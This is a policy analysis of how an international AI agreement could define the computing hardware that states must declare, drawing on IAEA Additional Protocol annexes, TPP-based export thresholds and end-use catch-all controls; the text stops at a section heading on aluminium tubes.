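# Closed hardware lists and catch-all clauses in declarations of AI computing power

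## Compute declarations and the question of what they must cover

A declaration is a formal report that a state, called the declaring state, makes under an international agreement. It sets out items, places or activities that a verifier may then check. The verifier may be an international inspectorate or the other party to the agreement. States already declare nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some researchers have drafted AI agreements under which states would also declare the specialised chips, or accelerators, that companies use to train and run large AI models, and the data centres that house them.

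Drafters of such an agreement would have to decide which hardware states must declare. They could write a closed list, under which a state must declare only the hardware on the list, or a catch-all clause, which also covers unlisted hardware that meets a general test. In an end-use clause, the test is what people use the hardware for, or may use it for. In an aggregate-capacity clause, the test is the combined capacity of a set of hardware, whatever its parts. The choice affects how certain a state can be about what it must declare, how easily a company or government can arrange its hardware so that none of it has to be declared, and whether a verifier can ever conclude that it has seen everything.

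### Why states would declare hardware

Governments worry about what AI models can do, and chips serve as a proxy for those capabilities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the view of the Board's independent scientists and not of the UN, argues that computing power ("compute") is easier to monitor and control than the alternatives. Researchers cannot yet look inside a model well enough to prove its properties to an outsider, and anyone can copy data and algorithms. Training the most capable models, however, takes a great deal of compute, and the amount developers use has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold chips, and engineers can measure what chips do. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, also makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

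These arguments concern compute in bulk and are much weaker for a few dozen chips in a university basement. The point about supply also needs qualifying, because TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs. A single manufacturer can therefore produce many different accelerators, so the list of products can be long even when few factories make them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, splits the verifier's job in two. The verifier must check that reported uses of compute comply with the rules, for instance that a developer trained a given model in the way it claims. It must also establish that there are no unreported uses, by accounting for everything the known AI data centres did and ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. The paper applies "declared" to uses of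 compute. But the verifier can't account for everything the known data centres did without knowing how much computing they could do, and a hardware declaration supplies that figure. If a state declares 10,000 accelerators and explains how each was used during the year, but has another 2,000 in a building it never mentioned, its explanation covers only five-sixths of its accelerators.

Requiring declarations also has a legal benefit, because failing to report a data centre then becomes a breach in itself. Without that duty, an inspector who finds an unreported data centre must still show that somebody used it to break a rule. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that an agreement can define a state's refusal to cooperate with inspection as a procedural violation, whatever the state was hiding. The benefit depends on the definition of declarable hardware, since a state commits no breach by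 omitting something it had no duty to report.

Declarations are weak evidence on their own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that the self-reporting national rules ask of AI developers does not remove the need for outside oversight. The Board still expects compute verification between states to begin with modest tools, such as self-reporting and audit trails cryptographically protected from tampering, because sophisticated checks built into the chips would take a few years to develop and install. It also warns that basic facts such as location and capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. This gives states a legitimate reason to want a narrow duty to declare, in addition to any illegitimate ones.

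How narrow a declaration can be depends partly on the agreement's purpose. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. An agreement with that aim does not need to count every accelerator in the world, but it does need a way to detect when many small holdings add up to a large one.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. Correctness means that what the state declared is true, and completeness means that it left out nothing it had to declare. If a state declares 5,000 accelerators at a named site, an inspector can test correctness by going there, opening the racks and counting. To test completeness, the inspector has to look for hardware in places that nobody has named, with no figure to compare against.

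Whether a declaration is complete depends on what the agreement requires states to declare. If the agreement has a closed list, a state can omit 4,000 powerful accelerators that are not on it and still submit a complete declaration. A drafter can therefore make completeness easy to reach by shortening the list, but the other parties will then learn little about a state's real capacity from a complete declaration.

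The nuclear field met this problem first, and its main answer is the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that widened what states report to the IAEA and where its inspectors may go. Under the older safeguards agreements, inspectors had focused mostly on declared nuclear material, which was a better way to check that declarations were correct than that they were complete. States that adopt the Protocol also report on related activities and equipment, some of which are listed in its annexes. These lists serve only to inform inspectors, and exporting governments control transfers under separate arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines. A compute agreement could keep the same separation, so that declaring a chip would not limit a state's right to buy, sell or use it.

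### One accelerator under three tests

Suppose a cloud company designs an accelerator for its own data centres, has a manufacturer make 4,000 of them and never sells one. The chip has an internal code name but no public data sheet, and it isn't on any list. The figure is invented, but the case is plausible because Google, Amazon and others design their own accelerators.

Under a closed list of named products, an official in the declaring state looks the chip up, fails to find it and has finished. The state owes nothing for any of the 4,000, however powerful they are. It can also be confident of that answer, and so can the verifier, because both are reading the same list. (A list can describe chips by their technical properties as well as by name, and an entry of that sort might catch this one.)

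With an end-use clause, the official has to find out what the company does with the chips. Suppose the clause covers hardware that a company uses to train large AI models. While the company uses its accelerators to recommend videos to customers, the state need not declare them. If the company switches 2,000 of them, half the total, to training a language model in March, those 2,000 become declarable that month. A verifier cannot tell whether the chips are declarable by inspecting them, because they are the same before and after the switch. A clause that also covered hardware that companies *could* use for training would avoid the sudden change, but it would cover nearly every accelerator.

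Under an aggregate-capacity clause, a state declares any set of chips whose total computing power passes a threshold, whatever the chips' names or purpose. The official needs to know how powerful each chip is, how many there are, and whether a set means the chips in one building, on one network, or with one owner. A set of 4,000 chips in one place would almost certainly pass the threshold.

The closed list is the weakest rule in this example, but that is partly due to the choice of example. Lists can cover too much as well as too little. If a university laboratory has a single NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator, a list that names the H100 obliges the state to declare it. An aggregate-capacity clause with any sensible threshold does not, and under an end-use clause the obligation depends on what the laboratory is doing with the chip.

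### Measuring capacity

An aggregate-capacity clause needs a unit that works for different chips. The usual starting point is Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls on chips:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second} \times \text{bit length}$$

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Neural networks consist largely of these operations. The TPP formula includes a factor of 2 because engineers by convention count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by bit length offsets this difference. A chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit operations has the same TPP at both bit lengths.

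NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the 2 in the formula is already inside it, and the calculation is

$$990 \times 16 = 15{,}840.$$

Starting from multiply-accumulates gives the same answer, because 990 trillion operations are 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, and 2 × 495 × 16 is again 15,840. Someone who put 990 into the same formula would get 31,680, which is double the correct figure. This mistake is easy to make when working from a data sheet. A state that made it would declare twice the capacity it has. If the drafters made it when they set the value of the H100 as a unit, every other chip, correctly calculated, would appear half as powerful as it is.

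One H100-equivalent is therefore 15,840 TPP. If the cloud company's accelerator performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counted the same way as NVIDIA's figure, it has a TPP of 8,000, or roughly half an H100-equivalent, and the 4,000 chips together come to about 2,020 H100-equivalents. One draft agreement defines a covered chip cluster as a set of AI chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, so 32 of the company's accelerators would be enough to form one.

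TPP reflects only the theoretical peak rate of operations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also mentions memory and the connections between devices as quantities that a verifier could examine. Two sets of chips with the same total TPP can differ considerably in their usefulness for training a large model, because training across many chips also depends on how fast they exchange data.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

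As of late November 2026, no international agreement appears to require states to declare their AI computing hardware. The most prominent AI talks between rival powers, those between the United States and China, concern incidents and risks.

China and the United States held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another exchange by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) has "artificial intelligence", but the terms of the agreement are otherwise much the same. Stan (2026) pointed out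 in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Stan also quoted Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". US officials said in September that the talks did not cover chip export controls.

Hardware was also absent from the Chinese side's expectations for November. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three directions: common grades of AI risk, rules on which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and a wider framework that would give more countries a voice.

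Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting brought no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, though China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The US-China dialogue on AI was a separate event. A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, dated it to the 27th, evidently of November, and an opinion article of 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. Both were published before there was a result to report.

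Meanwhile, Washington was acting unilaterally to limit Chinese access to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This makes a mutual declaration of hardware harder to imagine. The United States would learn from an honest Chinese declaration how well its export controls were working, including how many restricted chips had arrived despite them, and Beijing would presumably want something substantial in return. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

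Even the incident channel needs groundwork that neither government has finished. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo said that each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A compute declaration would also need domestic reporting and an agreed threshold. Companies own much of the hardware, so a government would have to make them report it before declaring it, and they would need to know which chips to include.

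## How a closed list defines what is declared

Under a closed list, an official checks whether an item or activity matches an entry. If it does, the state must report the facts the agreement specifies. The Additional Protocol contains two such lists, Annex I and Annex II, and governments have used them long enough to expose their weaknesses.

Annex I lists 15 activities, nearly all of which consist of making things for reactors, uranium enrichment plants or plants that reprocess spent fuel. They include the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes, zirconium tubes and nuclear-grade graphite, and the construction of hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. Once a year, the state describes the scale of operations at each location where one of these activities takes place.

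Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials in seven categories, from complete reactors to uranium conversion plants. Exporting a listed item triggers the duty to report it. Goodman and Stern explain in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that the exporting state reports every quarter, giving each item's identity, quantity and export date, and where the recipient intends to use it. The importing state has to confirm the import only if the IAEA asks.

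Neither annex requires an inventory. Annex II does not apply to a listed pump that a factory makes for a reactor in its own country, because the pump is not exported. A compute declaration would mostly concern hardware that a state already holds. Its drafters could copy the annexes' method of matching items to entries, but a match would have to carry a different duty, such as reporting how many chips there are, where they are and who operates them. Export reports would still be useful, because a verifier could use them to compare one state's account with another's, as the IAEA does.

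Matching an activity to a list can be simple enough for software to guide it. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency and the IAEA developed a tool, the AP Declaration Helper, that asks an official yes/no questions and indicates whether an activity is likely to be declarable. The official needs to understand the activity but not the treaty. Finding the activities is harder, according to Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017) in *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*. A nuclear authority may account for all the fuel in a research reactor and still not know about a private company that makes components for nuclear plants. Kovacic and colleagues recommend searching company websites, news reports and scientific journals, then putting each discovery through the questions. They also advise officials to record each finding that something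 is not declarable, so that they can explain the omission if asked later. A ministry compiling a list of AI accelerators would need similar records, since it would presumably know the large cloud companies but not every firm with a server room.

### "Especially designed or prepared"

Nuclear plants contain so much ordinary industrial equipment that a list covering all of it would be unmanageable. Many Annex II entries therefore apply only to items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, gives the example of entry 1.2, on reactor pressure vessels, which covers metal vessels especially designed or prepared to contain the core of a nuclear reactor. A brewery's steel tank is also a metal vessel, but the entry does not cover it.

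The phrase "especially designed or prepared" comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids its parties to supply such nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover the nuclear material involved. The treaty does not list the equipment. In 1971 a group of exporting states, later known as the Zangger Committee, began working out a shared technical interpretation of the phrase, and in 1974 it published a list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, another group of exporting governments, then produced a slightly broader version called the Trigger List. The IAEA's members took Annex II, the closed list in the Additional Protocol, from the Trigger List through an earlier voluntary reporting scheme, largely to avoid negotiating a new list.

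The phrase still makes the list depend partly on purpose. An inspector cannot always tell from measurements what a vessel was designed for, and may need the drawings or the customer's order. But the test is more stable than an end-use clause because it depends on the purpose for which the item was designed or prepared, which does not change when the owner finds a new use for it. The cloud company's switch from video recommendations to model training, for example, did not change what its engineers had designed the chips for.

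An entry for chips "especially designed or prepared" for training large AI models would be hard to apply. Manufacturers design many accelerators both to train models and to run them for customers, and buyers also use them for scientific computing. A state could therefore truthfully say it had no chips made especially for training. Drafters could choose a broader purpose, such as use in data centres, as US export controls do.

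### Choosing what goes on the list

In March 1997, while states were negotiating the Protocol, Richard Hooper, a senior IAEA official, explained how the agency had approached Annex I. It had tried to list every known process for obtaining nuclear material and then to identify indicators that each one was present. Hooper classed some indicators as necessary and sufficient conditions for the presence of a process that produces nuclear material, and others as merely suggesting one.

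He gave three examples, which Mayhew quotes from the IAEA's records. Beryllium metal only suggested a process, because people could achieve the same effects without it. Boron-10, an isotope used in reactor control rods and to prevent accidental chain reactions, was important for safeguards but also had other uses, so its presence did not necessarily imply a non-peaceful purpose. But tritium, a form of hydrogen used in advanced nuclear weapons, is so rare in nature that its existence indicates nuclear material somewhere.

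The negotiators left all three off the list. They excluded tritium even though it came closest to meeting Hooper's test, because some delegations argued that it was not essential to making weapons. The chair proposed adopting only the entries everyone agreed on and noted that states could amend the annex later.

Hooper's distinction can help with AI hardware if the process of concern is training a very large model. Accelerators are close to necessary for this, since no developer trains the most capable models without thousands of them, but they are not sufficient, because a company can use the same accelerators for years to answer customers' questions or recommend videos. Fast links between accelerators are the next best indicator, because a company running many small, separate jobs can manage with slower connections. But large models often need fast links to serve customers as well, and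 every data centre has ordinary network switches.

Power supplies and cooling equipment are much weaker indicators. Data centres and aluminium smelters both need power, so equipment that delivers 50 megawatts to a building is little evidence of what happens inside. Engineers can substitute one cooling method for another, just as they can find substitutes for beryllium. Listing either type of equipment would produce many declarations from hospitals, factories and ordinary data centres. An inspector could still use both as clues when looking for an undeclared site.

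None of this hardware is equivalent to tritium. The nearest equivalent is a trained model, since its existence proves that somebody trained it, but its owner can copy and hide the file. A hardware list would therefore have to start with accelerators, and perhaps the specialised links between them, and a match would show only that a state *could* train a large model.

### The Protocol's two research clauses

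The Additional Protocol relies only partly on lists. Article 2.a.(i) requires a state to give a description and the location of research and development related to the nuclear fuel cycle that does not involve nuclear material, if the state funds or controls the work. For research that the state neither funds nor controls, Article 2.b.(i) requires a general description and the location only of work specifically related to enrichment or reprocessing.

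These clauses describe categories, so an official has no list of experiments to consult. If a university chemist studies a method of separating metals that could also separate plutonium from spent fuel, the official has to decide whether the work is "specifically related" to reprocessing, and two competent officials could disagree. The drafters had good reason to accept that uncertainty, because nobody can list techniques that haven't been invented yet.

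The older safeguards agreements also define their requirements by function, so that they apply to any kind of nuclear fuel cycle. Goodman and Stern consider the annexes unusual in safeguards practice because they put a list of one period's technology into the legal instrument. A compute agreement could similarly list commercially available accelerators and describe a category for research on new kinds of AI hardware. The described category would require more judgement but probably generate far fewer reports.

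### How specific an entry should be

An expert panel discussed the annexes at a conference on nuclear materials in May 2023. The panel raised the question of whether technical specifications should be very specific, for accuracy, or general, for comprehensiveness, but did not settle it (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023, *Panel Discussion*).

The entry for primary coolant pumps, which circulate coolant through a reactor, illustrates the choice. It refers to pumps certified to "NC-1 or equivalent standards", a set of American engineering standards that has changed since 1997. An exporter who follows the wording closely may leave out a pump that only the newer standards cover, or report one that they no longer cover. Mayhew points out in *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* that the entry could instead be treated as an illustration, with states expected to report all primary coolant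 pumps especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. That version would go out of date more slowly, but exporters would lose a technical standard to check their products against.

General wording can also lead states to report too little. Annex II has a category for plants that fabricate reactor fuel but does not name the equipment they use, and Mayhew identifies this as a possible cause of under-reporting. The panel also found that states sometimes fail to report components of larger plants because they do not think they have to. A component sent to a laboratory or pilot project may go unreported for the same reason.

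AI hardware raises the same difficulty because companies buy it in several forms. A chip sits on a board, several boards make up a server, and a rack holds many servers. If a list refers only to "AI servers", a state might omit 500 accelerators kept in boxes as spare parts. If it refers only to chips, an official might overlook the ones inside a complete machine. An entry can avoid both problems by covering the chip and stating that it must be declared whether it is loose or installed.

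### Changing the list

The negotiators knew the annexes would go out of date. Some states wanted every party to approve each change, and others wanted a vote by the IAEA's General Conference, where all members sit. Critics thought both methods would make amendments too slow. Belgium proposed the compromise that became Article 16.b. The IAEA's Board of Governors sets up a working group of experts, to which any member state may send a representative. The group advises the Board, which then decides. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it and applies to every state's protocol at once, so that states do not end up with different lists.

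Four months is fast for an international agreement, but the procedure had never been used by May 2023, according to Sevini and colleagues. Goodman and Stern found that nobody had made a formal proposal in the 26 years since the Board approved the Protocol. An IAEA committee considered a review of the annexes between 2005 and 2007 but could not agree on any recommendation. Goodman and Stern add that the delay has become an obstacle, because states now regard what was meant to be a routine update as a significant step. Some may also fear having to change their domestic laws.

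The Nuclear Suppliers Group kept revising the Trigger List from which Annex II came. Sevini and colleagues count ten substantial additions between 1997 and 2013 that Annex II lacks, including heat exchangers, neutron detectors and special valves. One covers equipment for making uranium tetrachloride, the feedstock for enriching uranium by electromagnetic isotope separation. A state must therefore report exports of much of the equipment for this method, but not of the equipment that makes its feedstock. Amending Annex II could also shorten it. Nuclear-grade graphite has become much easier to obtain since 1997, and Mayhew suggests that experts might decide reports on it are no longer useful.

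A delay would be a bigger problem for AI chips. A list of product names written in 2021 could have included NVIDIA's A100 but not the H100, which NVIDIA announced the following year. A compute agreement that relied on names would need a review procedure that the parties actually used, probably at fixed intervals so that opening a review did not look like an accusation.

### Product names and technical parameters

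Drafters can reduce the need for amendments by describing chips by their measurable properties. A list of names is easier to use, since an official only has to read a label or an invoice, but it misses every new product. A list of parameters covers future products, provided that someone can measure those parameters and that they still reflect what makes a chip important.

The US export entry for AI chips, known as 3A090, uses parameters. A match means that an exporter may need a licence, which is a different consequence from a duty to declare, but the comparison works in the same way. The entry uses TPP together with performance density:

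$$\text{Performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area in mm}^2}$$

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies made by a process with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type used in advanced chips. Performance density therefore measures computing power per square millimetre of advanced silicon. The thresholds below are from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which contains the full text of the entry as of February 2025.

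| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip that meets either test in a part falls under that part. The entry has one exclusion, for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

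The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, changed the surrounding rules on 19 November 2026 but apparently not these thresholds. The new rule replaced an earlier worldwide licence requirement with more targeted ones, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It still uses 3A090 to identify the chips it covers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

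The H100 has a TPP of 15,840, more than three times the first threshold in 3A090.a, so it matches without any calculation of density. The cloud company's accelerator, with a TPP of about 8,000, also matches, although a list of named products did not include it.

Performance density matters for smaller chips. Suppose three data-centre chips each have a TPP of 2,000, with applicable die areas of 300, 500 and 800 square millimetres. Their performance densities are 6.67, 4.0 and 2.5. The first chip falls under 3A090.a, the second under 3A090.b, and the third outside the entry, although all three can do the same amount of computing at their theoretical peak. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers, but it also gives designers another figure to adjust to stay below the limits. The first chip would also fall outside the entry if a company had designed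 and marketed it only for desktop computers.

A parameter is useful only if somebody knows its value. The regulation bases a chip's peak rate on the highest figure its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. That works for NVIDIA's products, but the cloud company has no brochure for its accelerator. Under a declaration agreement, the company would have to supply the figure to its government, and a verifier might want to test a sample. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires such a test for certain exports to China. An independent American laboratory must check the specifications of every shipment, and may do so by sampling.

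Manufacturers have a similar difficulty when they make chips to someone else's design. The February 2025 text therefore presumed that an advanced logic chip was a data-centre chip under 3A090.a when a chip factory or packaging company exported it. The exporter could rebut this with a statement of the chip's performance from an approved or authorised designer, or with an attestation from an eligible factory or packager that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A factory can estimate the transistor count from the area of the silicon and the density of its own process, without knowing how fast the chip computes. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption for chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

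Parameters can also avoid the problem with the coolant pumps. Another part of 3A090 covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package with AI chips. It applies to memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, whether or not it conforms to the industry standard, so a revision of the standard does not change what the entry covers.

The Bureau has also moved towards more explicit entries. An earlier version of its rules extended controls to any other item on the US control list that met or exceeded the performance limits for chips or computers. In 2023 the Bureau replaced that wording with specific paragraphs in nine entries (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Exporters could then check the entry for their type of product instead of having to work out what a general phrase covered.

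### Why the choice of parameter is hard

A precise parameter can still measure the wrong thing. Annex II exempts "zero energy reactors", which it defines as reactors designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, but plutonium is only one of the materials that matter. Mayhew notes that the thorium fuel cycle does not produce plutonium, so the annex does not explicitly cover a reactor that runs on it.

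Export controls on computers had this problem long before current AI chips. For more than a decade, governments ranked computers by Composite Theoretical Performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinates export controls, agreed to replace that measure, and the United States adopted the new formula in April 2006.

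The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the old formula had become misleading because it counted operations on short numbers. Manufacturers had by then added circuits for such operations to cheap processors, mainly to handle sound and video, and counting them could double a machine's apparent capacity for scientific work. The formula also treated clusters of ordinary processors the same as vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and that mattered more for national security.

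Officials considered several alternatives. They could have simply counted processors, or added the speed of a computer's memory and internal connections to the formula. The Bureau rejected all of these because they raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. It chose Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only calculations on long, 64-bit numbers and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The unit is the weighted teraflop, and the main control threshold was 0.75. A vector computer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second:

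$$0.9 \times 0.83 \approx 0.75$$

A non-vector computer reached the 0.75 threshold only at 2.5 trillion operations per second, because 0.3 × 2.5 is 0.75. The Bureau described the 0.3 weighting as a rough approximation of how vector and non-vector computers compared across a range of applications. A different set of applications might have produced a different weighting, and so a different list of controlled computers.

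TPP reverses one of the main decisions of 2006 by counting operations on short numbers, because developers train and run AI models largely with them. It takes the highest result that the chip achieves at any bit length. An accelerator that could perform trillions of 8-bit operations per second but no 64-bit ones would have an Adjusted Peak Performance of zero, while its TPP could be well above 4,800. The older formula suited the scientific and military computing that governments worried about in 2006.

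TPP is also incomplete because it does not measure memory. NVIDIA's H200 has about the same computing power as the H100, but its larger, faster memory makes it better at running large models. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) treats the two as interchangeable when it converts TPP into a number of chips. The Bureau's January 2026 licensing rule for China accounted for memory by using two limits, a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Twenty years earlier, the Bureau had rejected memory bandwidth as too difficult to include in a formula.

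Thresholds also become outdated when the formula stays the same. When the Bureau converted its old limits in 2006, one was still 6 million theoretical operations per second, roughly the performance of an Intel 386, a 1980s processor. A list of AI chips with a fixed TPP threshold would eventually include ordinary computers too. The parties would then have to raise the threshold or process a growing number of declarations about hardware that no longer concerned them.

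## How end-use catch-all clauses work in export control

Export control lists leave out some goods that matter. A machine tool slightly less accurate than the listed kind may still be good enough to make weapon parts, and a buyer who has read the list can order that model. Since the 1990s, governments have therefore added end-use clauses to their lists. These clauses require a company to get a licence to export an unlisted item if it is meant for a specified purpose, such as building a nuclear weapon.

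The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a clause of this type. Besides the Trigger List, the Group keeps a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Under paragraph 5 of its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), governments should require an authorisation for the transfer of an item that is not on the dual-use list if the item is or may be intended, wholly or partly, for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity".

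The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the clause at its 2004 plenary meeting in Göteborg. A few months earlier, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. His network bought much of its equipment from ordinary commercial firms, so supplier countries had reason to want a way to stop a suspicious sale without first agreeing on a new list entry.

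Paragraph 5 covers any item, and the words "may be intended" let a government act on a possibility, but its purpose test is limited to nuclear explosive activity. The guidelines define this as work on a nuclear explosive device, its components or its subsystems, from research to maintenance. For listed goods, governments should also refuse transfers to nuclear plants outside IAEA safeguards, and transfers with an unacceptable risk of diversion to nuclear terrorism. Paragraph 5 includes neither ground. If a company wants to sell unlisted pumps to an enrichment plant outside safeguards, the licence requirement in paragraph 5 applies only if the sale may be connected with nuclear explosive activity. The government may still go further, because paragraph 8 lets each supplier government apply the guidelines to other significant items.

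Each government applies paragraph 5 to companies through its own licensing practices, since the guidelines do not bind companies directly. The guidelines encourage governments to tell one another about catch-all denials but do not require it. A buyer whose order one government has refused can therefore try a supplier in another country, where officials may not know about the refusal. Because the item is unlisted, those officials have no list entry to prompt them to look at the sale, so they have to become suspicious on their own.

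### The parts of a catch-all

For a catch-all clause to work, the law has to establish not just its purpose but also which items it covers, whom it binds, what triggers the duty, which authority decides and what the person must then do. The table compares paragraph 5 with Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation and with Part 744 of the US Export Administration Regulations, which contains most of the American end-use controls.

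| | Paragraph 5 of the Group's guidelines | Article 4 of the EU regulation | Part 744 of the US regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Anything not on the dual-use list | Dual-use items not on the EU control list | Any item subject to the regulations, or only certain entries, depending on the section |
| Person bound | Governments, which then bind their exporters | The exporter | Anyone who exports or re-exports the item or transfers it within a foreign country; under some sections, Americans who provide support |
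| Trigger | The item is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive activity | The authority informs the exporter, the exporter is aware of the use, or (in some countries) the exporter has grounds for suspicion | The person has "knowledge" of the end use, or the government gives notice |
| Deciding authority | National licensing authority | Licensing authority of the member state | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) |
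| Consequence | The transfer needs an authorisation | The exporter needs a licence, or must notify the authority and await its decision | The person needs a licence |

Paragraph 5 describes the item's intended use but does not specify what the exporter must know about that use. A company can hardly apply for a licence because of a weapons programme it has never heard of, so national laws have to specify the knowledge required, and they do so in different ways.

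### What the exporter has to know

Article 4 covers unlisted items intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. It also covers such items when they are intended for military use in countries under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods.

A company in the EU that wants to export an unlisted vacuum pump needs a licence if the licensing authority informs it that the pump may be intended for a nuclear weapon, even if the company believes the customer's innocent explanation. The previous EU regulation, *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), set the same condition. The United Kingdom kept that text when it left the EU and made the Secretary of State the informing authority.

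If the authority has not written to the company, but the company is aware that the customer wants the pump for a weapons programme, it must tell the authority what it knows. Officials, not the company, then decide whether the danger is serious enough to require a licence.

A company may also have only grounds for suspicion, for example when a customer that says it runs a dairy cannot explain why it needs a pump that resists uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas used in enrichment. Article 4(3) allows member states to require a licence in such cases but does not oblige them to. More than half have done so for suspected military uses, according to National Law Review. The entries for the Czech Republic and Denmark, among others, use the wording "grounds for suspecting" in the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), a notice of national rules for exporters.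 Suspicion alone may therefore create a duty for a company in Denmark but not for one in a country without such a law.

The United States uses a single knowledge test that also covers deliberate ignorance. Under the regulations, a person has "knowledge" of a circumstance if they know that it exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if they are aware of a high probability that it exists or will occur. Officials can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. The official guidance on warning signs gives the example of a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. An exporter who notices the mismatch and deliberately asks no questions cannot use their ignorance as a defence.

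BIS can also create the duty by notifying a company. Under section 744.23, which covers supercomputers and chip factories, it may require a licence for a particular export because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a restricted use. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* allows only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or somebody acting at that official's direction, to give individual notice. If the notice is oral, a signed version must follow within two working days. A company that receives no notice still has to apply the knowledge test.

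NVIDIA received a notice of this kind in April 2025. It told investors that the government now required a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip it had designed to stay below the limits in entry 3A090. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which one of the entry's tests begins, and its performance density was too low for the others. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July NVIDIA said the government had assured the company that it would grant the licences. Officials were thus able to restrict a chip just outside the list, and later relax the restriction, without amending the list.

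### The aluminium tubes bound for North Korea

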